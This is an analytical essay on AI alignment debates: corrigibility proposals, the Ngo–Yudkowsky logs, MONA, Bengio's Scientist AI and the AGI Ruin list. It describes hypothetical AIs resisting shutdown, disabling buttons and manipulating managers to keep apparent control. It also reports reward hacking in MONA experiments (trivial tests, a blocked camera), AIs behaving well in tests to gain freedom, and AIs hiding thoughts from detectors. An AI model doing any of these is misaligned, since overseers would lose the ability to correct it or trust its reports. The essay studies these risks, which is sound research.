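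If the AI is right about what people want, it does little harm by ignoring someone who is wrong to press the shutdown button. But people want the button mainly for cases where the AI has learned the wrong thing, perhaps because its makers gave it a faulty rule for interpreting human behavior. With a faulty rule, more evidence can make the AI more certain without making it more accurate. The AI might also find faster ways to learn what people want than deferring to them. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has imagined an AI that resists shutdown and takes its overseer's brain apart to find out what the overseer prefers.

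Russell's proposal may still be useful for a long time if the AI stays uncertain. It makes the AI correctable when the AI knows least, but the protection fades as the AI becomes more confident.

### Preferences about what happens along the way

Byrnes thought the difficulty came from the kind of preferences that MIRI's researchers had in mind. In *Consequentialism and corrigibility* (2021) he distinguished preferences over future states from all other kinds. An AI with only preferences over future states compares plans by how the world will be after they are finished, especially long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way. For example, a ranking of final states can't express the wish for people to *remain* in control, because an AI that only wants people to end up in control could take power now and give it back later.

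Byrnes sketched an AI that scores each plan on whether there will eventually be many paperclips and on whether people will remain in control, then combines the two scores. It could, for example, give each score out of 10 and take the average.

| Plan | Paperclips | People in control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize every factory | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Run one factory as instructed | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Charm the managers into approving everything | 9.5 | 8 | 8.75 |

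The AI rejects open seizure of power, as Byrnes hoped. But it picks the third plan, because the managers still sign every order and so appear mostly in control. Byrnes suggested that the AI might also reject any plan below a minimum score for control. A minimum of 9 rules out the third plan, but an AI with a strong search will then look for a plan that scores just above 9 and yields almost as many paperclips.

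Byrnes called it an important open question how an AI would learn such concepts and what it would do in strange situations where they break down. He agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI will have some preferences about the distant future. He argued only that it can also have other preferences, as people do, and that nobody had shown this approach to be doomed.

A commenter pointed out that the 2015 paper had already used a utility function over whole histories, consisting of the AI's first action, its next observation, and its second action. So MIRI's researchers had not failed simply because they considered only final states. Another commenter, in the comments on *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, objected that the mixture might be unstable. The part of the AI that cares about outcomes might exploit inconsistencies in the other part, like a trader running a money pump, until the AI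 cared only about outcomes.

An average of two scores can't by itself be pumped in this way, because it ranks every plan consistently. But the AI could be pumped if its idea of control depends on how it divides up a plan. It might accept each of twenty small steps because each seems to leave people almost fully in control, yet reject all twenty if it judged them together. A careful AI could check for this, but only if it wanted its idea of control to be accurate.

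The same commenter asked Byrnes to write down "the humans remain in control" mathematically for a toy environment. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalize such concepts, but that people still have them, for example the concept of going to a football game, which combines actions, expectations and context. He also said he had become somewhat more skeptical of this line of research. His answer shows that a mind can have such preferences, but people's concepts are not subjected to a superhuman search for exceptions.

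Byrnes returned to the subject in 2025 and wrote that Yudkowsky and others seem to expect very powerful AI to care only about outcomes, at least by default. One reader replied that this misrepresented Yudkowsky, who might well accept "impure consequentialism", a mixture of concern for outcomes and other preferences. Byrnes was not convinced, but he added a note to his article saying he might have misread Yudkowsky.

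The reader's more important point was that an AI may not pass all its values on to a successor. An AI that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants the same, but one that objects only to committing murder *itself* may not mind building a successor without that objection. The reader compared this to disgust at picking up insects, which doesn't stop people from getting someone else to do it. Another commenter worried that if an AI switched between two utility functions depending on the case, whichever was active would give it a reason to delete the other.

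Byrnes answered that some preferences about what happens along the way don't mention the AI. If it wants people to stay in control continuously, a successor that takes control from them frustrates that preference as much as the AI taking control itself would. He also thought that a sense of responsibility might extend to what a successor does, since someone who builds a robot to murder a friend is still a bad friend. This is a good answer to the problem of successors, but the AI's makers would still have to train it to have an idea of control that matches theirs.

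### Gaps in preferences, and corrigibility as the only goal

Elliott Thornley, who questioned whether coherence theorems apply to incomplete preferences, has proposed using such preferences to solve the shutdown problem. His AI would have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long before shutdown. It would be like the person who can't choose between the mountains and the sea but always prefers having $10 more.

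In the button example, this AI compares its options separately for each possible run length. A full run scores 10 points if the AI left the button alone and 9 if it gave up 1 point to disable it. If the operators still manage to stop it early, those scores are 0 and −1. Disabling the button is worse in both cases, and the AI does not count a longer run as making up for the lower score. Its designers therefore do not have to set a compensating reward exactly.

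But the same comparison gives the AI no reason to spend resources on repairs, and the AI has no preference against tampering if it uses no resources. The makers would have to address both problems another way, for example by penalizing tampering during training or by making repairs part of the task.

In 2024 Thornley and colleagues tried to train small AI agents to behave like this. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay the end of the run. The training reduced an agent's reward when it kept choosing runs of the same length, so the best policy was to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible in each run. The agents largely learned to do both. Agents trained in the ordinary way collected coins well but consistently favored particular lengths.

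The experiment shows that training can produce the behavior in a simple grid world. It provides much less evidence about a capable planner, which could vary the length of its runs during training because that earns reward, yet still care about shutdown elsewhere. An agent in a grid also can't deceive an operator or build a successor.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. If it has no other goal, the conflict between doing its task and accepting correction disappears. It would bring coffee because its operators asked for it, and stop if they changed their minds. Unlike an AI that is merely indifferent to its shutdown button, it would repair the button if it broke, because it wants its operators to be able to correct it. Harms hoped that even an AI that fell somewhat short of this would help people find and fix its remaining flaws.

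Harms's hope depends on which flaws the AI has. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of correction might protect its operators so thoroughly that they lost their freedom, because they couldn't correct it if they died. The commenter who pressed Byrnes for mathematics found the hope plausible but worried that an AI working out how to become more corrigible would have to think a great deal about how its idea of corrigibility might fail, and that this thinking might damage the idea it started with. Harms's proposal included toy mathematics but no experiment to test whether the errors shrink or grow.

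### Carlsmith's criticism

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about AI motivations in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He reads them as arguing that training will give AIs a messy set of strange drives, and that an AI acting on them with superhuman power would create a future that people find worthless. He accepts much of this for an AI that optimizes hard for long-term outcomes. But he thinks people should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he expects that the motivations of such AIs would not need to be as exact.

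According to Carlsmith, the usual argument for expecting AI takeover applies even to an AI with perfect long-term values. On this argument, such an AI would take control from fallible people because doing so would let it bring about a better future. The laser analogy implies the same, since a beam corrects for interference whatever its target. Better long-term goals would therefore not make an AI corrigible, so Carlsmith looks for safety in the AI's motivations about its actions.

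Carlsmith compares an AI that considers only whether its next action follows its instructions to a person who refuses to lie now, even if telling the truth will lead them to tell five lies later. That person isn't trying to minimize lying, and the AI isn't trying to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime. An AI that aimed to do that would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't follow instructions while switched off. An AI that considers only its next action has no such reason. He thinks MIRI's work on corrigibility suffered because it concentrated on agents that maximize one consistent utility function over time, and this kind of motivation doesn't fit that model well.

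People will still want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, so Carlsmith takes two older worries seriously. In the first, which he calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor", an AI that refuses to lie finds a way to take power without lying. The second is about how strong the AI's aversions are. In the button example, the AI gains 2 by disabling the button, so an aversion to tampering worth 3 would stop it, but the same aversion would not stop an AI that stood to gain 1,000. An enormous aversion might make the AI useless, because the AI would avoid any action with the slightest chance of counting as tampering.

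Carlsmith expects an AI's makers to rely partly on restricting what it can do. In the example, security that raised the cost of tampering to 4 made the button safe without changing the AI's goals. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares usually assume an AI so powerful that it could take over with almost no difficulty. For AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will do much of the later alignment research, modest motives and imperfect security might together be enough.

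He also argues that refusing bad actions is an easier task than bringing about a perfect future. An image classifier can identify most cats correctly even if its idea of a cat differs from ours, but the image it rates as most catlike might not look like a cat to us. An AI might likewise have a slightly odd idea of honesty that agrees with the human idea in every case that matters. This is plausible when the AI uses the idea only to reject actions, but less plausible when it also searches for the most profitable action it can still count as honest, because the search will tend to find the cases where the two ideas differ.

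Yudkowsky disputes part of this reading. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says the book does not rely heavily on the claim that nearly correct values lead to disaster, because current methods won't produce values that close to correct. He expects an AI's goals to look roughly right in training and to lead to very different outcomes outside it. In online material for the book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training, simply because it is more intelligent and has more options.

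Carlsmith answers that the change need not be so large. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no chance to do serious harm, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom. He admits that this fails if the AI behaves well in tests to get that freedom, and he is very worried that it might. His argument gives developers a reason to increase an AI's abilities slowly and in confinement, which they can do only if competition leaves them enough time.

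## Could less general AI do enough of the work?

Carlsmith's hope for AIs of intermediate ability is close to the position Richard Ngo defended in 2021. Ngo expected AI to become much better than people at understanding the world before it could outdo them at gaining power, and he thought people could use it in the meantime on problems they can't solve alone. He did not claim to know how to align an AI of unlimited power. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) interviewed him about the debate and his earlier report on AGI safety from first principles.

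### Why people seek power

Ngo argued that natural selection favored those of our ancestors who were good at finding food, surviving enemies and competing for position in a tribe, but did very little to make anyone good at science. He thought people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles taking over a tribe. A neural network trained on mathematical or scientific problems has no such history, so he expected it to become good at those problems without acquiring much of a drive for power.

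He added an argument about heredity, the *genomic bottleneck*. Children don't inherit what their parents have learned, because genes carry too little information, so each person has to learn about the world almost from scratch. This favors brains that can learn nearly anything. Yudkowsky later gave Scott Alexander a rough estimate of the bottleneck's size. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs of four possible kinds, or about 750 megabytes. If 90% of that does nothing and a tenth of the rest wires the brain, 7.5 megabytes are left for wiring a brain with 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, the adult brain would hold more than a million times as much information.

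Neural networks don't have this bottleneck. Gradient descent stores what a network learns directly in its parameters, and every copy of the network starts with all of it. Ngo concluded that people are more "agentic" than an AI needs to be to do the same intellectual work. By "agentic" he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time.

Yudkowsky accepted these facts about evolution but not that they explain everything. He said that eliminating five reasons something would go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. Jaan Tallinn suggested that differences between men and women might show that the desire for power is partly separate from intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that men may also seek power for unintelligent reasons, but that smart men and women both reason their way to seeking it. This is plausible for anyone who wants to change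 the world, but Ngo doubted that an AI trained only to answer questions would want to change it.

Tallinn also thought that AI developers had already copied the effect of the bottleneck. Dropout, a common technique, switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Yudkowsky saw the outline of an alignment scheme in the idea that networks are less general than people. A network might be capable enough for a pivotal act and still transfer its skills to new domains less readily than a person would.

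But he pointed out that such a network would also be worse at carrying its corrigibility over from the safe situations where people can train it to the dangerous ones where they can't. It would need a vast number of examples, and he didn't see where those would come from in a field like nanoengineering.

### An agent that loses track after a week

Ngo imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days, which becomes very good at finding patterns in the data. If it ran for a week or a month, it would forget what it was doing, much as GPT-3 lost track of a long text. It could reason powerfully in the short term, but long-term memory is a separate skill that its training never rewarded. Ngo thought an AI might lack self-awareness for the same reason.

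Yudkowsky doubted that the limit would stay where training had put it. He recalled that TransformerXL, a language model, had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then worked on passages of about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a factor of ten and said he would be a little surprised by a factor of a hundred. Yudkowsky added that an AI can get around a short memory if anything it reads, such as a file of its own notes, still depends on earlier events.

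A September 25 comment by Carl Shulman bears on how long such a limit would last. He wrote that if an AI makes fewer errors at each step of a long chain of reasoning, its overall performance may improve far more than proportionally. Suppose a single mistake ruins a task of 1,000 steps. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about one task in 23,000. At 99.9%, it finishes more than one in three. So an AI that stops working reliably after a day might need only a modest improvement at each step to last much longer, and companies would pay for that improvement because it makes the AI more useful.

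### Theorems and experiments

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed most about mathematics. Ngo imagined training one AI to propose theorems and another to prove them, and he expected the prover to go far beyond human ability without having goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove small results to help prove larger ones. But he thought a fixed outer program, like the one that directs search in DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero, might direct the work while a network supplied memorized patterns. Such a prover could plausibly become superhuman without being agentic.

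He thought science was more dangerous for three reasons. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientist also forms hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist must have a model of it. And science often requires choosing experiments based on what they will reveal.

Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally likely. One experiment would give the same result under both, so it would leave their probabilities unchanged. Another would come out positive 90% of the time if A is true and 10% of the time if B is, so a positive result would raise the probability of A from 50% to 90%. An AI that prefers the second experiment for this reason is already consequentialist on a small scale.

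Ngo thought this was a matter of degree. He said that some physics is barely different from mathematics, and that reading a file of results from a particle collider is very unlike steering a body through the world. Yudkowsky granted that an AI that only studies data it had no part in producing may be less dangerous than one that runs experiments. But he thought whether a task uses an ability at all matters more than how much of it the task uses. For example, he said that asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine isn't much different from asking them for a hundred million.

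He also kept asking what people would do with an AI they had weakened in this way. He told Ngo that if a rock could save the world, he could build "a very safe rock". Ngo admitted that he hadn't been specific about how people would use such an AI.

### Soares sharpens the objection

On September 18 Soares wrote down what he thought Ngo had been trying to ask. Yudkowsky had explained why a superintelligence would be coherent, and had accepted that odd, half-general systems might exist for some time before it. Ngo's doubts were about the period in between, where Yudkowsky seemed confident but hadn't explained why. Soares identified two claims. The first was that AIs able to end the period of danger differ in kind from their predecessors, which hardly matter. The second was that AI will cross this gap soon, when a company like DeepMind is close to building such a system, rather than in a far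 richer world where every major government has its own AGI project.

Soares noted that these claims need an argument that covers even "the dumbest system that can make a difference", not just the coherence of very intelligent systems. Ngo's hope requires that, as AI becomes more capable, it becomes useful enough to end the danger before it becomes dangerous itself. An argument that every AI becomes dangerous at some level of ability doesn't show that it becomes dangerous before it becomes useful enough.

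Soares added on Ngo's behalf that the success of GPT models seemed to be evidence against a general core of intelligence that matters in practice. He also contrasted consequentialism with the conservation of momentum, a law that people can apply almost anywhere and that has surprising consequences in many fields. He didn't see such consequences for consequentialism.

Soares guessed that Yudkowsky's confidence didn't rest on this one concept. He thought much of it came from imagining concrete scenarios and finding many realistic ones in which dangerous AI arrives suddenly, while the others seemed naive. That explains the confidence, but it gives someone who finds different scenarios realistic little reason to share it.

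### Chimpanzees and bounded tasks

A week later, Ngo pointed out in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI had mastered chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding with far less generality than people had expected those problems to require. He predicted that this would continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of science. Yudkowsky commented that he did not object to the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, before the world ended. But he did object to the idea that such an AI would design nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem.

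Ngo then questioned Yudkowsky's use of the gap between chimpanzees and people as evidence for a core of general intelligence. The two species have similar brains and separated quite recently, so Ngo doubted that evolution had given people a fundamentally new way of thinking. He suggested that the gap came instead from people's bigger brains, their small adaptations for learning from others (such as infants' attention to language), and the rich culture they grow up in. AI learns from human culture from the beginning, he argued, so it shouldn't make a sudden leap by discovering culture later.

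Ngo predicted from this that if people train an AI only to answer questions, until it is as good at this as a person, acting in the world should be about as hard for it as science is for chimpanzees. The AI researcher Beth Barnes found this unintuitive. She thought predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than living among chimpanzees and doing science do. Her objection is serious because anyone who can predict how people will respond to each of several messages can influence them by choosing which one to send.

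Yudkowsky said he had a detailed picture of which abilities current systems lacked, but that publishing a correct list would help people build AGI. He may have been right to keep it to himself, but as a result readers can't compare his explanation of the gap with Ngo's.

Ngo also distinguished three kinds of training that he expected to contribute to AGI:

- *Self-supervised training*, in which a network learns to predict text, code or video.
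- *Task-based reinforcement learning*, in which people reward an AI for doing well on bounded tasks.
- *Open-ended reinforcement learning*, in which an AI earns rewards for achieving long-term goals in rich environments.

He attributed most of his probability of catastrophe to open-ended training. He thought such training was a long way off, because real-world results take a long time to arrive and rich artificial environments are hard to build. He expected that AIs trained on bounded tasks would have changed the strategic situation by then.

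Yudkowsky agreed that bounded tasks could make training safer, but he thought the added safety came entirely from the bounds, with human feedback contributing little or nothing. He also disagreed with Ngo about artificial environments, because setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it. Multiplying two large primes, for example, is much easier than recovering them from their product. If he was right, developers could start open-ended training sooner than Ngo hoped.

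### Shallow and deep cognition

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of the October 4 log, which MIRI lists as the end of their discussion, on the difference between *shallow* cognition, which combines many memorized patterns, and *deep* cognition, general problem-solving that carries over to new domains. Yudkowsky considered GPT-3 shallow. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum, arguing that a network that memorizes more and more patterns has to start finding the abstractions behind them. He admitted he had reached this view only after the GPT models succeeded. Yudkowsky accepted the point about abstraction but doubted that networks built like GPT-3 could reach human depth.

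Ngo tried to show that Yudkowsky's position required a coincidence. Yudkowsky used to say that the distance in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is small, since both are general intelligences with nearly the same brain. If narrow AI became better at research than the village idiot but never caught up with Einstein, its limit would happen to fall within that small range. Yudkowsky answered that he suspected the limit was below the village idiot's level. Ngo called this a strong prediction, and they tried to turn it into a test.

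Ngo suggested giving people at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month and then comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. He said a fair test would have people read a thousand online arguments about inflation and practice writing similar ones. Ngo then asked about a future model that could hold its own against an economics professor. Yudkowsky replied that a model might do this by repeating points it had read, without any ability to do science. He also didn't think good reviews of an AI's papers would settle the matter, because he thought many published papers contribute nothing to science.

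Each of these answers is reasonable on its own, but together they left Ngo with few observations that could count against Yudkowsky before an AI did something momentous. Yudkowsky did say that inventing nanotechnology would count. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does only a small part of that job. An inventor must also abandon old generalizations, find new ways to represent a problem, decide which questions to ask and plan how to answer them, in a field where nobody can produce a billion training examples. If an AI can do all this, he asked, "why is it not also noticing that the world contains humans?"

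Ngo found the point about AlphaFold fairly persuasive. He still expected people to find clever ways of combining narrow systems, for example by training one to generate simulated data for another. Yudkowsky replied that if there are too few examples to train the second system, there are also too few to train a system to generate more. Ngo became more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump. He also began to expect AGI later than he had before, which would leave more time to use narrow AI.

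Yudkowsky said he could not absolutely rule out a scientist with "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour", though it would surprise him. Ngo predicted that mathematics, like Go, would turn out to need only shallow thinking, and Yudkowsky also felt that mathematics was shallower than science. AI systems have since produced new mathematics, but this does not by itself favor either man's view, because both thought it possible.

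### Alexander on tools and agents

Scott Alexander's January 2022 essay *Practically-A-Book Review* treated the debate as a dispute about whether *tool* AIs, which do a job when someone asks, can be kept separate from *agents*, which pursue goals. He imagined GPT-∞, a language model like GPT-3 except that it continues any text perfectly. Given the opening of a paper that solves alignment, it would write the rest, but it would also correctly continue a story about what a malevolent superintelligence does in our present situation. So a system that only predicts text would have to be able to work out an excellent plan for taking over the world.

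Alexander's example supports Yudkowsky's claim that the abilities are close together, but it doesn't show that GPT-∞ would carry out the plan, or even produce it for someone who asked for the alignment paper. As with Ngo's hypothetical planner, much depends on who writes the prompt.

In a 2022 chat, Alexander asked Yudkowsky how consequentialist various AI systems were. Yudkowsky said that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, was much less consequentialist than a person, as far as he knew. It predicts text very consistently, he said, but a blender also blends apples consistently, and nobody thinks that is the blender's goal. He would suspect consequentialism if the blender rejected oranges, got itself off the counter and found apples in several different houses. He said AlphaGo, which searches through possible moves, was consequentialist about Go but nothing else. He added that the training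 process that produced GPT-2 was roughly consequentialist.

This fits the conservation claim, because the selection happened in training, even though the finished model did little selecting itself. It also supports much of Ngo's case, since GPT-2 was far more useful than a blender and no more dangerous. Tallinn had asked a similar question in September 2021: whether cognition without goals was a contradiction. Yudkowsky answered that it never quite becomes a contradiction, and that a pocket calculator does useful work without being consequentialist. But he thought any big task at the human level would contain subtasks that require a search.

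Alexander also asked about an AI trained to play the video game Minecraft. Yudkowsky thought developers might get away with training even a human-level AGI to do this if the test environment exactly matched the training environment, nothing the AI did in training could harm anyone outside, and the loss function captured everything people wanted. He said that no known task that could save the world meets these conditions. He therefore accepted that bounded training can work, but left Ngo to find a bounded task that is important enough.

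### MONA

In January 2025, Rohin Shah and other researchers at Google DeepMind published MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method that develops the idea of bounded tasks. It is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an AI learns a series of actions that earns a high reward in a way its makers didn't want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. If r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ at the second and so on, it reinforces the first action according to

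r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number of at most 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA instead uses

r₁ + A₁

where A₁ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be in the long run. The overseer makes this judgment without waiting to see how things turn out. So the AI learns to take actions that look promising to the overseer, and gets no credit for a scheme that pays off later in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

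In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Suppose the program has a 60% chance of passing thorough tests and a 100% chance of passing trivial ones. If passing is worth 1 and γ is 1, ordinary training credits thorough tests with 0.6 and trivial ones with 1, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, an overseer rates the tests on their merits. If thorough tests get 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2, the model learns to write thorough tests. In the actual experiment, ordinary training did teach the model to make its tests too easy, and MONA largely prevented this.

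The researchers also used a loan-review task and a grid world. In the loan-review task, ordinary training led a model to pass itself disguised information that it was not supposed to use. In the grid world, an agent learned to block a camera so that it could push extra boxes into a hole. MONA avoided both behaviors, even though the overseer could not detect the hack, because the training never rewarded the first step for what it made possible later. But the two tasks with language models had only two steps each, so they are weak evidence about projects that last for months. MONA also does not prevent an AI from cheating within a single step.

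According to the conservation claim, if an AI trained with MONA reliably achieves a hard goal, something must still select for distant outcomes. In MONA the overseer does this by design. The AI can then make only plans whose steps people recognize as useful in advance. Yudkowsky could reply that inventing nanotechnology takes many steps whose value nobody would recognize, and that a very capable AI might earn approval by misleading the overseer. Ngo could reply that people can often recognize a good idea they would never have had. Researchers can test on long projects how much better than its overseer such an AI could become, at least at levels of ability where a failure is harmless.

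### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, and his colleagues went further toward removing agency. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its developers would not train it to please people or achieve goals, and it would keep considering many theories in case the most likely one is wrong.

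One proposed use is to check the actions of other AIs. If D is the data and T a theory, the probability that an action a does harm is

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(harm | a, T)

with the sum running over the theories. Suppose one theory has probability 0.9 and puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, and another has probability 0.1 and puts it at 30%. The total is about 3.1%, so a rule that blocks any action above 1% would block this one. A system that trusted only the likelier theory would let it through.

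The paper proposes and argues for a design, but its authors had not built or tested a full Scientist AI. Calculating exact probabilities over all theories would take far too much computing power, so they propose training neural networks to approximate them. This reopens the 2021 dispute about what gradient descent finds. The authors expect a network with a suitable training objective to predict better as it grows, without acquiring goals. Yudkowsky thought training on some hard intellectual tasks would produce general planning inside the network, however its makers described the task.

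Under the conservation claim, a Scientist AI could be safe while it only answers questions, because it achieves no real-world goal by itself. Somebody else has to decide what to ask and what to do with the answers. If a person asks how likely each of a million plans is to succeed and follows the likeliest one, the person and the machine together are selecting by outcomes. As with the hypothetical planner, a short program that asked the questions and carried out the top plan would turn the system into an agent. Bengio and his colleagues want the system to help choose experiments, which already goes some way in this direction.

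The Scientist AI needs less of this when it is used as a check on other AIs, because it has to recognize harmful actions but not find useful ones. The agents it checks would then produce the useful plans, searching for ones whose estimated harm is below the limit. If the Scientist AI underestimates the harm of even a few plans, a strong enough search will tend to find them.

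## What did the AGI Ruin list keep and add?

In June 2022, about three months after MIRI posted the last of the logs, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. It flatly rejected Ngo's hope that an AI could be weak enough to be safe and still do enough to save the world. It also expanded on arguments that had come up only briefly with Ngo, about why people will get a single chance and why experience with weaker AIs may not prepare them for it.

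### Form and contents

Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried several times to produce a well-organized account and failed. He explained that people have different reasons for thinking they would survive AGI, and some get upset if he doesn't begin with the point that matters most to them. He instead published a "poorly organized list of individual rants". The format fits his earlier request that readers not say he has a main idea, but he does rank his points here, writing that practically all of the real lethality comes from having to succeed on the first critical try.

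Three remarks, numbered −3 to −1, come before the list. In the first, Yudkowsky assumes that readers accept two older ideas: that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and that AIs with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things, such as resources. In the second, he sets his standard for success, saying he would accept an AGI that carries out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

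In the last remark, he says that none of the problems on the list is impossible to solve in principle. He compares today's alignment ideas to the sigmoid, a complicated function that most neural networks used for decades before researchers found that the much simpler max(x, 0) worked far better. Alignment may have equally simple solutions, but he expects that people won't find them in time.

In items 1–9, Yudkowsky argues that the problem is deadly and that nobody can avoid it by building only weak AI. Items 10–36 cover technical difficulties with carrying alignment over from training to dangerous situations (10–15), giving an AI the goals its makers intend (16–24), reading its thoughts (25–33), and schemes such as having AIs check one another (34–36). In the last seven items, he complains that the field of AI safety has no plan and can't recognize progress, which affects whether anyone will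 solve the problem in time but not how hard it is.

### What Yudkowsky kept from 2021

"AGI Ruin" uses the word "consequentialist" in only one of its 43 items, the one on corrigibility, but it restates much of what Yudkowsky told Ngo about consequentialism.

| Item | September 2021 | June 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | He could build a very safe rock, but what would people do with it? | A sponge is safe, but someone else still destroys the world six months later. | Kept |
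| 6 | The first AGI must perform a pivotal act. Melting all GPUs needs about the right level of power. | The same, except that the GPU example is a "mild overestimate". | Kept, slightly softened |
| 7 | He can't think of an act that a barely superhuman AI could perform. | "There are no pivotal weak acts." | Sharpened |
| 8 | The first driver of red cars that training finds can probably drive blue ones, though an exception is possible in principle. | The solutions that are easiest to find carry over to unwanted problems, and all methods for driving red cars work for blue ones. | Sharpened; half the item keeps the qualifier |
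| 9 | People might survive by running a superintelligence in a lethal area, such as nanosystems, that is less dangerous than others. | The builders must run a system that could kill everyone, and keep it safe as they would a reactor core. | Kept |
| 22 | Deep problem-solving patterns carry over between subjects. | A simple core explains why, and alignment has no such core. | Sharpened and extended |
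| 23 | Corrigibility is contrary to what makes a good optimizer. | It is "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning". | Kept |
| 24 | With a textbook from the future, one could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. | Teaching corrigibility is like teaching a system that understands arithmetic to say 222 + 222 = 555. | Same illustration, opposite use |
| 30 | Human approval doesn't make a planner safe, but a hypothetical planner might be noticeably less dangerous. | People can't check any output that is powerful enough to save the world. | Sharpened; concession dropped |
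| 32 | Predicting text about deep reasoning already takes general ability. | Words show only the surface of thought, so imitating them probably can't produce powerful AI unless it contains an inner intelligence that works people out. | Kept, with a new reason |

In 2021 Yudkowsky kept correcting Ngo's summaries by adding phrases such as "by default". "AGI Ruin" has a disclaimer at the top, but states many items without qualifiers. Quoting item 7 alone therefore attributes to Yudkowsky a stronger claim than he made to Ngo.

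Yudkowsky argues for item 7 on the grounds that anyone trying to stop all other AGI projects faces opponents of roughly equal ability. If people can't already beat those opponents, they need an AI that can do things they couldn't have worked out themselves. That is reasonable, but AlphaFold also does something people couldn't do, and it is harmless. To show that no weak pivotal act exists, Yudkowsky would need an argument that rules out combinations of many such systems, and he doesn't give one.

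Item 30 has a similar gap. Yudkowsky writes that people won't be able to work out *all* the results of a superhuman plan, but a reviewer may only need to rule out disastrous ones. His best answer is in item 36. People in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because they didn't know the physics behind it. A plan could likewise exploit facts about the human mind that nobody has discovered. Reviewers could reject every plan that relies on something they don't understand, but this would make the AI less useful, and Yudkowsky thinks it would then be too weak.

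Yudkowsky also became less generous toward one of Ngo's arguments. In September 2021 he had called it indisputable that the genomic bottleneck makes people more agentic. In item 15 of AGI Ruin, he predicts that readers will "rationalize" reasons why the lesson of human evolution doesn't apply to gradient descent, and gives the smaller information bottleneck as an example. This doesn't contradict his earlier position, because he had never agreed that the difference makes AI safe. But he answers the objection only by saying that evolution is our one example of an optimizing process producing general intelligence.

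In item 4, Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world, five others will be too. He says that if all the powerful actors hold back, this only delays the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stops completely across the whole Earth. By 2025, he and Soares were arguing for that kind of halt.

### The first critical try

Item 3 explains Yudkowsky's passing remark to Ngo that people would have to get dangerous things right on the very first try. A try is critical when the AI is capable enough that a failure kills everyone. For example, the AI could design a nanosystem and pay someone to assemble it, or break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. People can learn from the earlier failures of weaker systems, but nobody would survive a failed critical try to learn from it.

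To see how much retries matter, suppose a safe AGI depends on ten separate solutions, each with an 80% chance of working the first time. The chance that all ten work the first time is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If engineers could try each solution up to three times, each would have a 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% chance of working, and the chance that all ten work would be about 92%.

How much this matters depends on how many of the problems show up early, in systems that can't kill anyone. Yudkowsky expects that many won't. In item 13 he considers an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. He argues that if we know nothing else, we should guess that this problem will appear about midway through the sequence of problems, with about half first appearing after it. A developer who found most of the problems in small systems would have good reason to reject that guess.

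Items 10 and 11 are about the step from training to use. Developers can't train an AI by letting it try to kill its operators and then penalizing it. They have to train it where it is too weak to do harm and hope that its alignment carries over to situations where it could. They also can't train it on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, so its ability has to carry over as well. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that is useful for a pivotal act will always be working far outside the conditions it was tested in.

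None of this depends on the conservation claim. A reactor's control software doesn't select plans, but it could pass every test at low power and still fail at full power. Someone who rejects everything Yudkowsky told Ngo about consequentialism still has to explain how to avoid a fatal first failure. If the conservation claim is true, the failure is worse, because an AI that selects actions by their outcomes may also work around attempts to repair it.

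Item 27, on reading an AI's thoughts, also does not depend on the conservation claim. Suppose an AI has 100 harmful lines of thought, and a detector flags 90 of them. If developers train the AI until the detector finds nothing, they may have removed the 90 and left the other 10, or taught the AI to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. They can avoid this by using the detector only to test the AI, but then they need another way to fix what they find.

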